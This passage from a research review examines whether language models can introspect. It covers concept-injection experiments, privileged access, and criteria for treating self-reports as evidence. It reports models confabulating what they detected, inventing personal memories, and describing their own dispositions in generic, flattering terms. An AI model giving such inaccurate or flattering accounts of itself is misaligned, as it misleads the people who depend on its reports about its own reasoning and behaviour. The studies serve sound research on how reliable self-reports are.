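Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injecting 821 concepts into two large open models. When they injected at the most effective point in the network, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model reported one in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models were much worse at naming the concept, with success rates of at most 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

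Qwen seems to have detected a real signal that something was unusual, then confabulated the content with a common word. That signal was also noisier than the control trials suggest. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, though it reported injections more often.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what the models were detecting. An injection makes a trial unusual, so a model that detects only that something is odd would pass Lindsey's test. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original kind of test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When they added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial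 apart.

Singh and colleagues' argument is strongest for the open models they tested. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, and in another experiment by Lindsey, Claude models could both name an injected concept and correctly copy the sentence they were given. This suggests that the models don't simply mistake an injection for something in the text. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

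Sometimes a model reports on its state by reading its own text, as anyone else could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models estimated their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

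### Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do

Philosophers call a person's special way of knowing their own mind "privileged access". Dana, for example, knows that she is hungry without watching herself open the fridge. The usual test for privileged access in a model is whether it can report on itself more accurately than another model with the same evidence can report on it.

Studies conflict on whether a model can predict or explain itself better than another model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise found that models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. But Karvonen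 and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's, and for each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own.

Similarity between models can also look like self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that in tests of judgments about language, this similarity explained most of the advantage models seemed to have in reporting on themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

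Blandfort and Pawar suggest a hypothesis that would help explain why Lindsey found some accurate reports about injected concepts while they found almost none about dispositions. What happens while a model produces one answer leaves traces in its activations, and a model may learn to read them. The activations for any one answer don't record how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. A childhood is a more extreme case, because a model that was never a child has no trace of one to read.

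### When a self-report should count as evidence

Šekrst, who ran the diary experiment, proposes two conditions for counting a model's report as evidence about its inner states. The word "I" must refer to the system that produces the report, and the reported state must help produce it. When someone says it is raining, listeners learn about the weather because the rain is part of the reason the person said so. Playing a recording of the same sentence tells listeners nothing about today's weather, even though its meaning is the same.

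From these conditions Šekrst derives three requirements, all of which a report must meet:

1. The report stays the same when the question is reworded, even if the new wording presupposes the opposite answer.
2. "I" refers to the system under all of these wordings.
3. Either no stage of training made this form of words the model's default, or an experiment shows that changing an internal state changes the report. Researchers must be able to identify that state by something other than the reports it is supposed to explain.

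OLMo's statements about consciousness fail this test. They change with the wording, the standard denial came from training, and nobody has shown that the statements depend on a relevant state. The most persuasive part of Šekrst's argument is that it applies the test equally to claims and denials. If we treat a trained "yes, I am conscious" as evidence only about the training, we should treat a trained "no" the same way.

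One objection is that people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. Šekrst replies that human reports also vary with the state they describe. A stronger stimulus produces a stronger report, for example, and the reports stop under anesthesia. Šekrst also accepts that Lindsey's experiment meets the experimental part of the third requirement, though only in a narrow area and with low reliability, so a machine could in principle pass.

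But the first requirement is too strict where researchers can measure how often a report is wrong. In Lindsey's main experiment, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injections and gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If half of all trials contain an injection, the chance that a reported injection is real is at least about:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 87%

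Lindsey also tried asking "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup. Opus 4.1 then said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one:

0.42 / (0.42 + 0.20) ≈ 68%

Other wordings can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), background information about introspection cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's. A report that varies this much would fail Šekrst's first requirement. Yet a report that is right 87% of the time is useful evidence, and one that is right 68% of the time is still somewhat useful. When researchers can create the state being reported, they should measure the error rate for each wording and trust the report accordingly. Nobody can do this for consciousness, so Šekrst's stricter rule makes sense there.

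The rule can also exclude true statements as evidence. Training has made "I'm an AI and have no childhood" a default answer, so on Šekrst's reasoning, a model's saying it adds no evidence that it is true. We know it is true from how developers build models. A tester should accept the statement as correct, but shouldn't conclude that the model searched its past and found nothing.

### Why stopping invented memories would not fix the rest

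All four kinds of report can go wrong in a similar way, because the model produces fluent, plausible text whether or not it has access to the relevant fact. It fills a gap with "apple" much as it fills one with a sister's kitchen. A tester who has seen a model invent a quarrel has good reason to check its other statements about itself.

An invented memory is entirely false, whereas a report on reasoning or inner states can be partly right. We know without looking inside a model that it never had a mother or fell out with a schoolfriend, and more access to its internals could not make such a memory more accurate. But a model reporting on its reasoning can name one real influence and omit another, and a model can detect that a concept was injected but guess the wrong one.

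This difference also explains why invented memories are relatively easy to suppress. In Chen's experiment, telling the model that it had no past almost eliminated them. The instruction worked by supplying the correct answer, which is the same in every conversation. A prompt can't supply the correct explanation in the same way, because the true explanation changes from one answer to the next. It can tell a model to mention everything that influenced its answer, but the model can comply only if it can identify those influences.

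Suppressing invented memories could make the remaining claims more misleading. Suppose a model answers the SWIS with "As an AI, I have no personal conflicts, but I always weigh both sides before I respond." The first half is true and sounds candid, which may lead readers to believe the second. But the second half is a claim about a disposition, and Blandfort and Pawar found that self-reports of this kind were generic and flattering. The tester still has to check it against the model's behavior.

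A model that invents one memory may still report other things about itself accurately. For example, it may make up a sister but correctly identify the line in its story that led it to choose a 5. Editing that line and rerunning the rating would show whether the line affected the choice.

None of these studies tested whether improving one kind of report improves the others. A researcher could test this by running the same model with and without Chen's instruction. Each version would answer a recall prompt, solve questions with planted hints, predict how often it gives way to users in various situations, and try to detect injected concepts. If only the rate of invented memories changed, the instruction would have corrected one false claim without making the model's other reports more reliable. Training that rewards honesty more broadly might improve several kinds of report at once, and a researcher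 could check this with the same four measurements.
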